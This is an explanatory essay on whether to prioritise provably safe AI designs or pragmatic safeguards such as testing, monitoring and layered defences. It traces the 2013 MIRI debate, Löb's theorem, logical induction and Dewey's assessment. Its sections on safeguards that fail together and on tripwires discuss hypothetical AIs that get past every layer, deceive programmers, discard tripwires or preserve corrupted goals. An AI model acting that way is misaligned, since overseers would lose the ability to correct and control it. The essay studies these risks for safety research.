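# Provably friendly AI or pragmatic safety: how to divide effort between Plan A and Plan B

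## The question and the dispute it came from

People who want to make advanced artificial intelligence safe can follow two plans. Plan A is to concentrate on AI designs that researchers can formally prove safe before running them. Plan B is to reduce the risk without a proof in any way that helps, such as by testing, monitoring and restricting the systems that companies build, or by slowing those companies down through laws and treaties. Both plans draw on the same small pool of researchers and money. Their supporters also have a more basic disagreement about whether anyone can make a powerful AI safe after building it with other aims in mind.

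The argument goes back to the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, held that the designers of an AI more capable than humans must work out the theory of its safety before writing the program. In January 2013 two sympathetic critics published a short essay on why that plan might fail. Yudkowsky answered them in the comments, and the exchange covers much of what people still argue about.

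Both labels now have other uses. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they need, from strong international cooperation with about ten years for safety work (Plan A) down to a small team inside an AI company with very little institutional support (Plan D). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Safety there depends mainly on confining AIs to guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents AI with provable properties only as a best case for later.

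### What it means to prove something about a program

A proof about a program, like any mathematical proof, is a chain of steps that ends in the claim being proved. Each step follows by a stated rule from axioms or earlier steps. The first job is to write the claim as a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do.

The specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers has two clauses. For every finite list, the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

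Suppose the program sets one number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the number it set aside just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. Assume the program sorts every list of *n* numbers correctly, and give it *n* + 1. By assumption, it sorts *n* of them correctly. When it inserts the last one, everything to the left is smaller, everything to the right is at least as large, and no number has been lost. So the program also sorts lists of *n* + 1 numbers correctly, and therefore lists of every length. Testing cannot establish this, because there are 2<sup>320</sup> different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

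A person can check that argument by eye. For longer programs, people write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, where a small trusted program checks every step. This confirms whether the proof establishes the specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right. The sorting example makes the method look better than it is, because everyone agrees what "sorted" means, whereas nobody has yet specified "good for humans".

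### Friendly AI, and theory before code

"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for an AI more capable than humans whose goals stay good for humans, even after it changes itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) introduced the term by describing how such an AI behaves. It benefits humans and does not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however capable it later becomes.

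He attached two restrictions that together rule out much of what an engineer would try first. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would stop working as the AI improved. Designers should also assume, as a precaution, that they cannot restrain the AI by force.

Both restrictions make the most sense if a hard takeoff is possible, meaning a jump from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it, too fast for people to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky expected very fast improvement partly because an AI could improve itself, hardware would be easy to add, and transistors are faster than neurons. Others doubted it, and he debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008 and again in 2011 without settling it. In the alternative, a soft takeoff, people would have time to study systems of roughly human ability and repair what went wrong.

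The 2001 text names the problem, but the rule that theory must precede code came later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 proposals for building an AI and realising what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. By 2001 he had noticed that friendliness was a problem, but he had still not stopped. He concluded that he should not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He wrote that a risky step can kill you even though the argument that it is the best available option may be sound. Being the most careful of several projects gives no protection either, because a project's safety doesn't depend on how it compares with the others.

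Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on that essay. He argued that anyone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it will take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever does the theory first will probably not be the first to build one. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. If the plan is to launch only an AI known to be friendly, skipping the friendliness work does not speed it up. That is true of the institute's own project, but it doesn't address the other projects, which Legg was worried about.

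### The essay of January 2013

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed this worry into a full critique in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*. They described the institute's plan as first developing the perfect theory, then implementing it as a safe, working artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) before anyone else built one. This ambitious theory would include a decision theory (a rule for choosing actions) that stays consistent when the agent reasons about itself. It would also include a formal description of human values, or at least a method for determining them, and a blueprint for the mind itself as an ideal reasoner that revises its beliefs by the laws of probability.

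Fox and Sotala granted that the institute led in the theory of friendliness, because almost no one else worked on it, but they saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI. The AGI projects open to inspection at the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that deliberately let many mechanisms interact, and a team willing to use any trick that works will usually progress faster than one that has to understand each trick. People at the institute had told them that friendliness research would speed up the building too, because safety cannot be added afterwards and the research forces the right basic design decisions. Fox and Sotala answered with the case of AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly rational agent. Its developers had hoped to scale it down to something practical but had so far produced only toy systems. They argued that a perfect theory of friendly AI would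 also have to be reduced to approximations.

Their first conclusion was that developers who ignore friendliness will probably finish before a provably friendly design is ready, and that somebody should prepare for this. The institute hardly contested it. A commenter speaking for it wrote that its design probably would not have a lead, but that the institute could still try while also seeking influence over whoever would lead AGI development in ten to forty years.

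Fox and Sotala next concluded that pursuing a provable design could be right even with poor odds of success, if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AGI. They conceded that nothing less would be enough in that case. But nobody knows that a hard takeoff is certain, and if the takeoff is soft, early and imperfect AGIs might serve as test subjects or even help with the research. One reader denied that speed matters so much, because nobody can debug a system towards an aim they cannot state, and even slow-growing AIs with the wrong goals would end up in control. On this view, the theory is necessary either way, though it may be a little less urgent if the takeoff is soft. This seems right, but it leaves open Fox and Sotala's narrower question of whether stopgaps are worth having in the meantime.

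The last of the three conclusions has held up best. Implementing even a provably friendly design will involve compromises and errors, so the running program will not be provably friendly and will need the same protections as any other. The proof might also be wrong. In the thread, a research assistant in cryptography described a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it for a thesis. The institute agreed here too. Its representative wrote that complete proofs of friendliness are impossible and that several layers of safety, technical and social, would be necessary.

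Yudkowsky was less accommodating, complaining of "lots of strawmanning" and denying that Friendly AI had ever been a concept of perfect safety. He wrote that his methods were the least he could find that brought the probability of failure below 1. The record mostly supports his denial. The 2001 text does describe a perfect Friendly AI that creates zero risk, but as an exercise to go through before considering trade-offs. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic). In it, Yudkowsky said that he would happily take a 99.999 per cent chance of success, but doubted that statistical testing could give a superintelligence even a 90 per cent chance. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot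 to Mars, for which engineers prove certain properties, test some parts statistically and build in spare hardware, though he warned that the AI work would be much harder.

Still, the charge of strawmanning applies more to the essay's wording than to its reasoning. Fox and Sotala had themselves remarked that there is no such thing as 100 per cent safety, and none of their conclusions depends on the institute seeking it. For example, the argument about the race depends only on proofs taking time.

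### Three questions in one dispute

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was to the technical part of Plan B, which the thread called heuristic safety and which means imperfect safeguards for AI systems that were not designed to be provable. He had seen many such ideas whose inventors thought they might have a 40 per cent chance of working, and he judged that none had any chance. This objection changes the subject of the argument, and it helps to separate three questions that the participants kept conflating.

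One reader who thought Plan A could succeed pointed to Coq and said that proving a large program correct is very hard and very expensive, but not impossible. The same side noted that ordinary desktop software ran to some 200 million lines of code, while one group had built a prototype with similar functions in about 20,000, so perhaps most of the code that makes proof so hard is avoidable. A sceptic replied that a working AI may need a jumble of modules, for attention, vision, memory and handling subgoals, that is still too big to prove correct. Another doubted that friendliness is a clear enough notion for any theorem about it to mean much. One contributor who had worked with the institute said the general view there was to act on the assumption that a proof is possible, because humanity's chances look bad otherwise. That may be a good reason to try, but it rests on pessimism about the alternatives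 and is not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

*Can Plan B work at all?* Its supporters in the thread argued for defence in depth. If several unreliable safeguards fail for different reasons, an AI is less likely to beat all of them than to beat any one. The reply was that a mind far more capable than ours would find one flaw nobody had thought of and use it to get past every layer, so the safeguards would not fail independently. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires, automatic checks that halt a system when it does something suspicious, as a fallback. He valued them because they can show early that an approach is unsafe, so that its builders can abandon it. In his view, builders who instead patch the fault and carry on are committing suicide. He also told Karnofsky's group that a design that starts from safety can leave many parts open, but he saw little hope of putting a safe architecture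 on top of a system already built. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that the more technical safety work people have done in advance, the later they can add safety to a system.

*How should people and money be divided?* Someone who thinks Plan A is unlikely to succeed may still put everything into it if Plan B is hopeless, and someone who admires Plan A may fund Plan B because time is short. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 discussion thread, a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford defended other methods as less likely to work but more likely to be implementable. Another participant could not see how working on a method less likely to work could do more good. They were using "work" in different senses. A finished Friendly AI might be much safer than a finished stopgap, but contributing to the stopgap might still do more good if the Friendly AI will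 never be finished. Fox and Sotala illustrated the same trade-off with invented odds. They also considered a division of labour in which the builders of messy AGIs develop the safeguards while the institute, as the only organisation really working on the formal theory, concentrates on that theory.

Weighing the two plans this way assumes that a stopgap has some real chance of working. Yudkowsky argued that it has no real chance with an AI that rewrites itself, because if each rewrite carries a small independent risk of corrupting the AI's goals, failure becomes nearly certain over enough rewrites.

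## Why repeated self-modification is said to require proof

### The arithmetic of a billion changes

Suppose that an AI rewrites part of its own program *n* times, and that each rewrite has the same chance *p* of damaging its goals, whatever happened at the others. A single rewrite leaves the goals intact with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* rewrites do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

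1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

One failure is enough to matter, because from then on the AI judges every further rewrite by its damaged goals.

In his reply to Fox and Sotala, Yudkowsky imagined a billion modifications. If *p*, the chance that any one modification fails, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, failure is practically certain. To keep the total chance of failure near 1 per cent, *p* has to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing could hardly establish a figure that low, because it would take about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it.

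Yudkowsky concluded that designers must avoid a separate chance of failure at each rewrite. He thought this might be possible because an AI at first rewrites itself inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably, so exact methods might work. The obvious exact method is to accept a new version only with a proof that it keeps the old version's goals. However, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a system can trust its own proofs.

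Proof seems most worth wanting in a system that changes itself because it stops the risk from growing with each rewrite. Some risk remains, since the method of proof may contain a mistake, which can then spoil every rewrite. But the designers take that risk only once, when they adopt the method. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the method is wrong, the risk from this cause is at most 5 per cent, whether the system rewrites itself once or a billion times.

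Hardware limits what a proof can guarantee. One commenter pointed out that a single flipped bit in memory could change the aims of a perfectly designed program, but thought reliable hardware was probably the easier engineering problem.

### Shared flaws and repairs

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but another participant denied that they are. A design either contains a flaw that corrupts rewrites or it does not. If an unproved design has a 10 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, even a billion rewrites carry a total risk of only 10 per cent.

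The designers would also learn something from early rewrites. If the flaw, when present, spoils half of all rewrites, then ten clean rewrites reduce the probability that it is present from 10 per cent to about one in 9,000. If it spoils only one rewrite in a million, ten clean rewrites barely change that probability, yet the flaw, if present, will almost certainly spoil at least one of a billion rewrites. Testing is therefore good at detecting flaws that often cause failures but bad at detecting those that rarely do, which are the ones that matter when the number of rewrites is huge.

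The total risk also stays bounded if *p* falls fast enough. If the first rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of failure and each later one has half the previous one's chance, the total never rises above about 2 per cent. The same participant suggested that an AI might achieve something like this by using its growing computing power to make ever safer changes. But someone would have to give it that policy. An AI might instead accept a fixed chance of one in ten billion per rewrite to save effort. The total risk would then reach nearly 10 per cent after a billion rewrites and keep rising.

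Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that the fourth or tenth generation of the system may solve a problem its designers missed, so nobody can assume that a bug will survive a billion changes undiscovered. The reply was that the bug may be in the code that decides which changes to make, and an AI that wrongly identifies bugs may add new ones while trying to remove the old. The commenter answered that a half-finished AI might still correct itself as it learned more about its intended purpose.

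That answer works only for some errors. An AI has a reason to repair an error that makes it bad at planning, because bad planning hinders almost any goal, but it has no such reason to repair an error that replaced one goal with another. As someone in the thread put it, learning what its designers intended is no different from learning the mass of the Moon. The AI knows one more fact, but its goal doesn't change.

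The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes a related argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI will try to preserve its goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if they change. One participant concluded that the AI would help prevent its goals from drifting accidentally. This is somewhat reassuring if the goals are right at the start, but an AI whose goals have already gone wrong has the same reason to preserve them. Another participant doubted that a sloppily built AI would have a goal system in this strict sense.

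Several people in the thread asked why self-modification couldn't simply be forbidden. The usual answer was that an AI unable to edit its own code can still write a new program and run or simulate it. Any AI that learns as humans do will also have to write code that it later thinks with, so the line between learning and self-modification is hard to draw. One defender of the ban replied that designers could keep the goals in read-only hardware. The AI could then imagine how it would reason with different goals, but it would still evaluate the results by the original ones. That might prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't stop an AI that finds a way to run its new program on someone else's computer.

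### Successors that companies train

Most of this discussion assumed a program that rewrites its own source code many times with nobody checking in between. AI companies do not currently produce new models this way. A current model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts in many small steps. The model does not make these adjustments itself in pursuit of its own goals. People choose the training method and data, run the training, test the result and decide whether to release it. AI systems do a growing share of the programming and research behind their successors, but under human direction.

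This changes both numbers in the formula. Suppose a company trains twenty successors in a row. If each has a one in a thousand chance of acquiring dangerous goals that nobody notices, the total risk is about 2 per cent. At one in a hundred it is 18 per cent, and at one in ten it is 88 per cent. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest. There are few steps, but *p* could easily be far larger than anything in Yudkowsky's example, because each step is big and no one proves that the new model has the aims its makers intended.

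Human checks between steps are the main reason to expect a lower total. If testers catch nine dangerous successors out of ten, and the company discards them, a *p* of one in a hundred falls to one in a thousand. Unlike the AI in the 2013 example, a company can also go back to an earlier model. But testing helps less than these figures suggest if the company uses the same tests every time, because tests that miss a fault once will probably miss it again.

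The argument from a billion unsupervised changes does not describe how AI is developed today. It would fit better if AI systems designed, trained and approved their own successors faster than people could follow. The number of changes could then rise quickly while the checks weakened, especially if the AIs doing the checking came from the same family as the AIs they checked and shared their flaws.

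### Plans that feel 40 per cent likely to work

Yudkowsky has contempt for plans that their inventors give a 40 per cent chance of working. His reason, given in the exchange with Fox and Sotala, is that someone content with those odds will never think the plan through in enough detail to find out that its real chance is close to zero. Most obstacles to a vague plan stay hidden until someone tries to say exactly how each part would work, and only a person with a higher standard will bother to try.

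A safeguard from the same thread illustrates this. One participant proposed making the AI cautious about the Earth, so that it would at least leave the planet alone if its goals contained a mistake. Another asked what that meant. Even this modest-sounding precaution needed a specification that nobody had. An AI that is merely indifferent to the Earth will destroy it as a side effect of something else. If the AI instead prevents the rest of the universe from having any effect on the Earth, humanity can never leave, even if the AI turns out well otherwise.

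The other example is the tripwire. An AI that rewrites itself will decide whether to keep the tripwire, and will keep it only if its goals rank being suspended and examined above continuing to run. Yudkowsky called designing such goals a hard open problem. Someone who planned only to add a tripwire, which looks easy to write, would not have noticed this problem.

He advised picking out a part of the problem and asking how to solve it "and know that you've solved it". He thought this was the only way to develop skill. He predicted that people who followed the advice would soon give up on adding friendliness to an AI that someone else had designed, because it would look harder than building the whole AI themselves. He compared adding friendliness in this way to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

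This is good advice about research, and the two examples support it, but it is much weaker as an estimate of Plan B's chances. If a plan is vague, nobody knows its chance of success, but that doesn't make the chance zero. Yudkowsky had seen many bad proposals, which is some evidence about the next one. But readers of the thread had to take his underlying analysis largely on trust, and one who agreed with him asked whether it was public. Fox and Sotala had already applied the same suspicion of human judgement to predictions of failure. They wrote that a gut estimate of 99 per cent "really means" 70 per cent, and that a claim that heuristic safety is almost certain to fail should be discounted in the same way.

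Plan A also does poorly by this standard. In 2013 nobody knew how to build an AGI or how to specify friendliness, so the belief that researchers could prove an AGI friendly was a guess. One sceptic compared the project to studying the properties of railways before the invention of the wheel. Yudkowsky could answer that his method at least exposes its gaps early. That is an advantage, but people working on stopgaps can use the same method, for example by proving that one small part of a monitoring system does what they think it does.

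### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth helps most when the layers fail independently. If an AI has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three safeguards, and these chances are independent, it has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, the chance is still one in ten, so two of the safeguards add nothing.

Engineers call the second case a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. Even a small chance of such a failure can make up most of the total risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI finds a weakness common to all three safeguards, and they are otherwise independent, the total risk is about 5.1 per cent. Adding more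 safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

A weakness shared by several safeguards, such as a common power supply, is more dangerous with an intelligent opponent than with bad luck, because an AI whose goals conflict with its safeguards has a reason to look for it. That is why the critic of layers in the 2013 thread expected a single gap to defeat them all. The defender complained that this gave the AI "magical powers", and insisted that a second layer always helps unless the failures are perfectly correlated or the layers weaken each other. That is correct, but the improvement may be tiny. According to OscarD, extra layers can even do harm, because more components interact in more ways, give attackers more to exploit and make the system harder to reason about.

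A third participant restated Yudkowsky's view as the claim that layers add some safety to an AI with badly designed goals, but never enough to justify building it, whereas well-designed goals would add enough. The participant found the claim about layers plausible but was not convinced that well-designed goals would be safe enough, or that anyone could produce them. Safety researchers also often do not get to decide whether to build the AI. If a company is going to build it anyway, a layer that reduces the risk from 50 per cent to 45 per cent may be well worth having, even though no sensible person would choose to run a 45 per cent risk.

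Yudkowsky's answer about tripwires was addressed to people who do make that decision. He distinguished automatic checks, such as code that detects an AI beginning to look for ways to deceive its programmers, from signs that a human observer might notice but nobody can yet describe in code. Either can warn the builders to abandon a failed strategy, but neither can rescue it, because a patch that stops the alarm may remove only the symptom it detects and leave the cause in place. This is more likely the less the builders understand the system. Yudkowsky's refusal to allow any patching looks too strict if they can find the cause and check the repair independently, and his warning applies best when they cannot.

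Layers also help less against more capable opponents. OscarD compares a superhuman AI to a state's hackers attacking a computer that has only consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software. Such attackers can use flaws that nobody else knows about, and more products of the same quality will hardly slow them down. Chris Leong, commenting on the essay, said that six children standing in a line in front of a tank are not defence in depth. Against weaker opponents, a layer that will probably fail can still cause delay, raise an alarm or make the attack require more resources. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, limits its project on layered safeguards to near-term AI systems in high-stakes uses, where the case for layers is strongest.

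For a superintelligence, OscarD would far prefer one strong, fairly simple argument for safety, with steps that are easy to check, to many weaker ones. But OscarD adds that even a strong argument may have an unforeseen flaw in its method, so the common-mode objection applies to Plan A too. If every copy and successor of an AI depends on one specification, a mistake in it affects them all. A proof is therefore a reason to put less effort into safeguards that resemble each other, but hardly a reason to omit those that would still work if the proof were wrong.

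### Proof as the only path

Ten years after the exchange, the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro made a broader claim for proof in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start from the need for security against a hostile AGI, or against people who use one for harm. They want every powerful program to come with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, and the hardware to block any program without one. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is extremely hard, so people need to understand only the specification and the checker.

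This scheme deals with repeated modification differently, because it does not require the AI that wrote the proof to have good goals. Yudkowsky's approach requires each version of an AI to pass its goals reliably to the next. With an outside checker, an untrustworthy version could propose a successor, but the hardware would reject the successor unless the proof was valid. The remaining risk lies in the specification, the checker and the hardware, which all versions share.

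The authors state their claim with varying strength. In the abstract, they say that provable safety is the only path that *guarantees* safe and controlled AGI. This is close to true by definition, since they count only a mathematical proof as a guarantee. Later they say that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival. That is a much stronger claim, because people often survive dangers without a guarantee.

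Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument for requiring proof uses Gödel's completeness theorem. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any situation in which all the axioms hold, and the theorem says that a statement true in every model can be proved from the axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.

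The theorem is sound, but it implies that there is a way to violate the property only when no proof exists at all. A machine with ten on/off switches has 1,024 possible states. If none of the states it can reach is dangerous, a complete list of them proves that the machine is safe. The same holds in principle for a real computer, but the list would be far too long to write. So a safe machine always has a proof, but people may never find it, and their failure to find one does not show that the property can be violated.

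The axioms raise another problem, since they have to describe the world as well as the computer. If they leave too much out, a safety property that holds in the actual world may be unprovable because it fails in some other situation the axioms allow. If they are wrong, a disaster may happen despite a valid proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel making a similar point, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would stay close to its original goal, except for a fictitious design that needed an infeasible amount of computation. If he is right, no feasible AGI design could meet a requirement for such a proof.

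Tegmark and Omohundro have another argument that does not depend on Gödel. They concede that a system could be safe without anyone writing down a proof, but people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, and a hostile AGI could manipulate both. Passing tests is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because tests can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain. Training a model on human judgements of its answers has the same limitation. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that a method which reduces bad behaviour without removing it is not safe against prompts designed to elicit it.

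All this is correct about guarantees, but it establishes a need for proof only if we also assume that an opponent will find any remaining gap and that the result will be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky made the same assumption when he dismissed layered safeguards, and it is far more plausible for a superintelligence than for a system of roughly human ability. Tegmark and Omohundro also ask supporters of other approaches to explain in detail how they guarantee success. Plan B cannot do this because it offers no guarantee. It could still be the better choice if the proofs are not ready in time, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some components of their proposal do not yet exist.

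Their proposal also uses defence in depth, with a proof at each layer. To stop terrorists from using an AGI to make and spread a virus, they would require proofs of safety from the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the factory that sells the chips, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that release it. This would be stronger than layers of ordinary safeguards if the specifications were right, but the layers could still fail together if they all used the same faulty checker. They would begin with properties that are easier to state than "do not harm humans", such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof of that would be useful even if no one ever proves an AGI safe, so it would help under Plan B as well.

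## The attempt to build a theory of reliable agents

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began to work mainly on the theory behind its plan. Its researchers called the programme highly reliable agent design, or agent foundations. They wanted a mathematical account of how an agent should reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about and can rewrite itself. With such an account, a designer could state precisely what a system was doing and perhaps prove that it would keep doing it. The researchers did not set out to write an AI or to prove an existing program safe.

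The natural starting point was AIXI, the definition of a perfectly rational agent that Fox and Sotala had cited as a warning. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, partly because some of those programs never stop and no general method can identify them. AIXI also treats itself as outside the world, so it cannot represent an action damaging its own hardware.

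Repairing this meant solving several problems. An agent needs a rule for making decisions when others can copy or predict it. The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, yet the people who take only the closed box end up richer. An agent also has to estimate the probability of mathematical claims it has no time to prove or disprove, and to judge whether it can trust a successor too clever for it to simulate. The work on trust and on mathematical uncertainty best shows how far the programme got.

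### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe. Its proofs use a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same policy and also uses *T*. It would like to argue that the successor will act only when *T* proves the action safe, that whatever *T* proves is true, and that everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

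To use this argument, the agent has to prove within *T* that *T*'s own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. The notation □*P* means "*T* contains a proof of *P*". Löb showed that if *T* proves □*P* → *P* (if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true), then *T* proves *P* itself. So *T* can prove that a proof of *P* would be reliable only when it can already prove *P*. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

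The derivation uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel showed how to construct in any system that includes arithmetic. Let *L* be a sentence equivalent to □*L* → *P*, and assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. The following argument can be carried out inside *T*. If *L* has a proof, then so does □*L* → *P*. □*L* has a proof too, because a line-by-line check of the proof of *L* can be carried out in *T*. Together these give a proof of *P*. This establishes □*L* → □*P*, and the assumption turns it into □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore □*L*, and from these two it proves *P*.

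An agent can still rely on a proof it can read, such as a proof that a bridge will stand. The difficulty arises when it has to approve actions in advance without being able to list them. This happens when it builds a more capable successor, because the point of building one is to get plans that the agent could not have found itself.

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker system than its maker has. Call the basic system *T*<sub>0</sub>. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with extra axioms stating that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and let *T*<sub>2</sub> be *T*<sub>1</sub> with extra axioms stating the same about *T*<sub>1</sub>. Agent A, which uses *T*<sub>2</sub>, can approve agent B, which uses *T*<sub>1</sub>, because A's axioms state that whatever *T*<sub>1</sub> proves is true. B can approve agent C, which uses *T*<sub>0</sub>, for the same reason. But C has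 no such axioms about *T*<sub>0</sub> and cannot prove what they would state, so it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself and must either build a successor with a still weaker system or build none.

A chain of a billion successors would need a billion layers of these axioms, and the designers would have to choose the number of layers in advance. The loss at each step might hardly matter for designing bridges, since the systems differ mainly in what they can prove about other proofs. But a self-improving agent depends on that ability, and each generation has less of it than the last.

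Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents like themselves. They found technical ways to avoid it, but acknowledged that these only partly resolved the puzzle. They also left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it acts on probabilities instead of proofs. An agent can't avoid the obstacle just by considering only proofs below some length, because Andrew Critch, then at the institute, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. MIRI announced this result belatedly in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The result can also be used to design programs that cooperate. If two programs can read each other's code, and each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, then under suitable conditions both cooperate.

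Tegmark and Omohundro's outside checker avoids the obstacle because people, not the AI, decide whether to trust the proof system.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

People trust their own reasoning without having proved it sound, because they think it is probably right. An AI could do the same if it had sensible probabilities for mathematical statements. But standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however hard the proof is to find. Someone who has not computed a remote digit of pi should give it about a one in ten chance of being a 7, even though the digit is already determined.

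In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities. It works like a betting market. Each day an algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 for tickets that pay 1 if a particular mathematical statement is true, and these prices serve as its probabilities. Simulated traders, each following a fast program, buy and sell the tickets while a theorem prover slowly settles one statement after another. The algorithm sets the prices so that the traders' combined bets can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. As a result, no fast trading strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

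This condition implies that every price settles towards a limit, and that the limits obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can generate an endless list of provable statements, the prices along the list approach 1, even if the theorem prover takes far longer to prove them. Otherwise some trader could keep buying the tickets cheaply. The algorithm also learns what its own prices are, and learns to expect that its later prices will be at least as good as its current ones. It grows confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within a search of any length it can compute, but it never becomes certain that they are consistent, so there is no conflict with Löb or Gödel.

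This was real progress on self-trust, but it is far from a safe design. The guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could replace the prices of the first billion days with random numbers, and the algorithm would still satisfy the condition. A self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers its first rewrites too. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. Even a fast version would govern only what an agent believes, so an agent with terrible goals could use it as well as one with good goals.

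### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his view of the programme. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but had not produced one they found persuasive. He settled for a simpler version, which holds that people may be unable to intervene once some advanced AI systems are running, and that even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. On this argument, designers without a satisfactory description of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they need that description first.

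Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfactory, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that everyone should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody can describe its workings well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that this research would provide such a description. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design, predict or repair a real AI system. Attempts to describe modern machine learning in that way had taught researchers little. The theory might also require too much computation, and practical approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive.

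He tentatively put the chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI at 25 per cent. He then considered how few AI researchers supported it. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of the institute's papers for Open Philanthropy. Some thought parts of the work were novel and impressive, but the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He therefore put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help at about 20 per cent, assuming that people did relatively little other safety research.

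Dewey made his last reduction because he was about 75 per cent confident that training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of was more promising. Drawing on the researcher Paul Christiano, he argued that this approach leaves a fair amount of room for error. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would object to being killed, and one that starts out roughly right will ask them what to do and accept correction. If this works, a theory of ideal agents adds little. He ended up about 10 per cent confident that the institute's theory would be very helpful.

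The reception among researchers was weaker evidence than it looks. Dewey half admitted this, since he thought the institute's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. His argument about real systems has held up better. Companies went on to build their most capable AI by training neural networks rather than deriving its designs from axioms of rational agency. This is weaker support for his preferred alternative, since a system can learn from human data and still fail to acquire the aims its makers intended.

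Even at 10 per cent, Dewey wanted some of the research to continue, because few others would pay for it and it could turn out to matter more than he thought. He thought the institute was about the right size to find that out, and he was undecided about funding its expansion.

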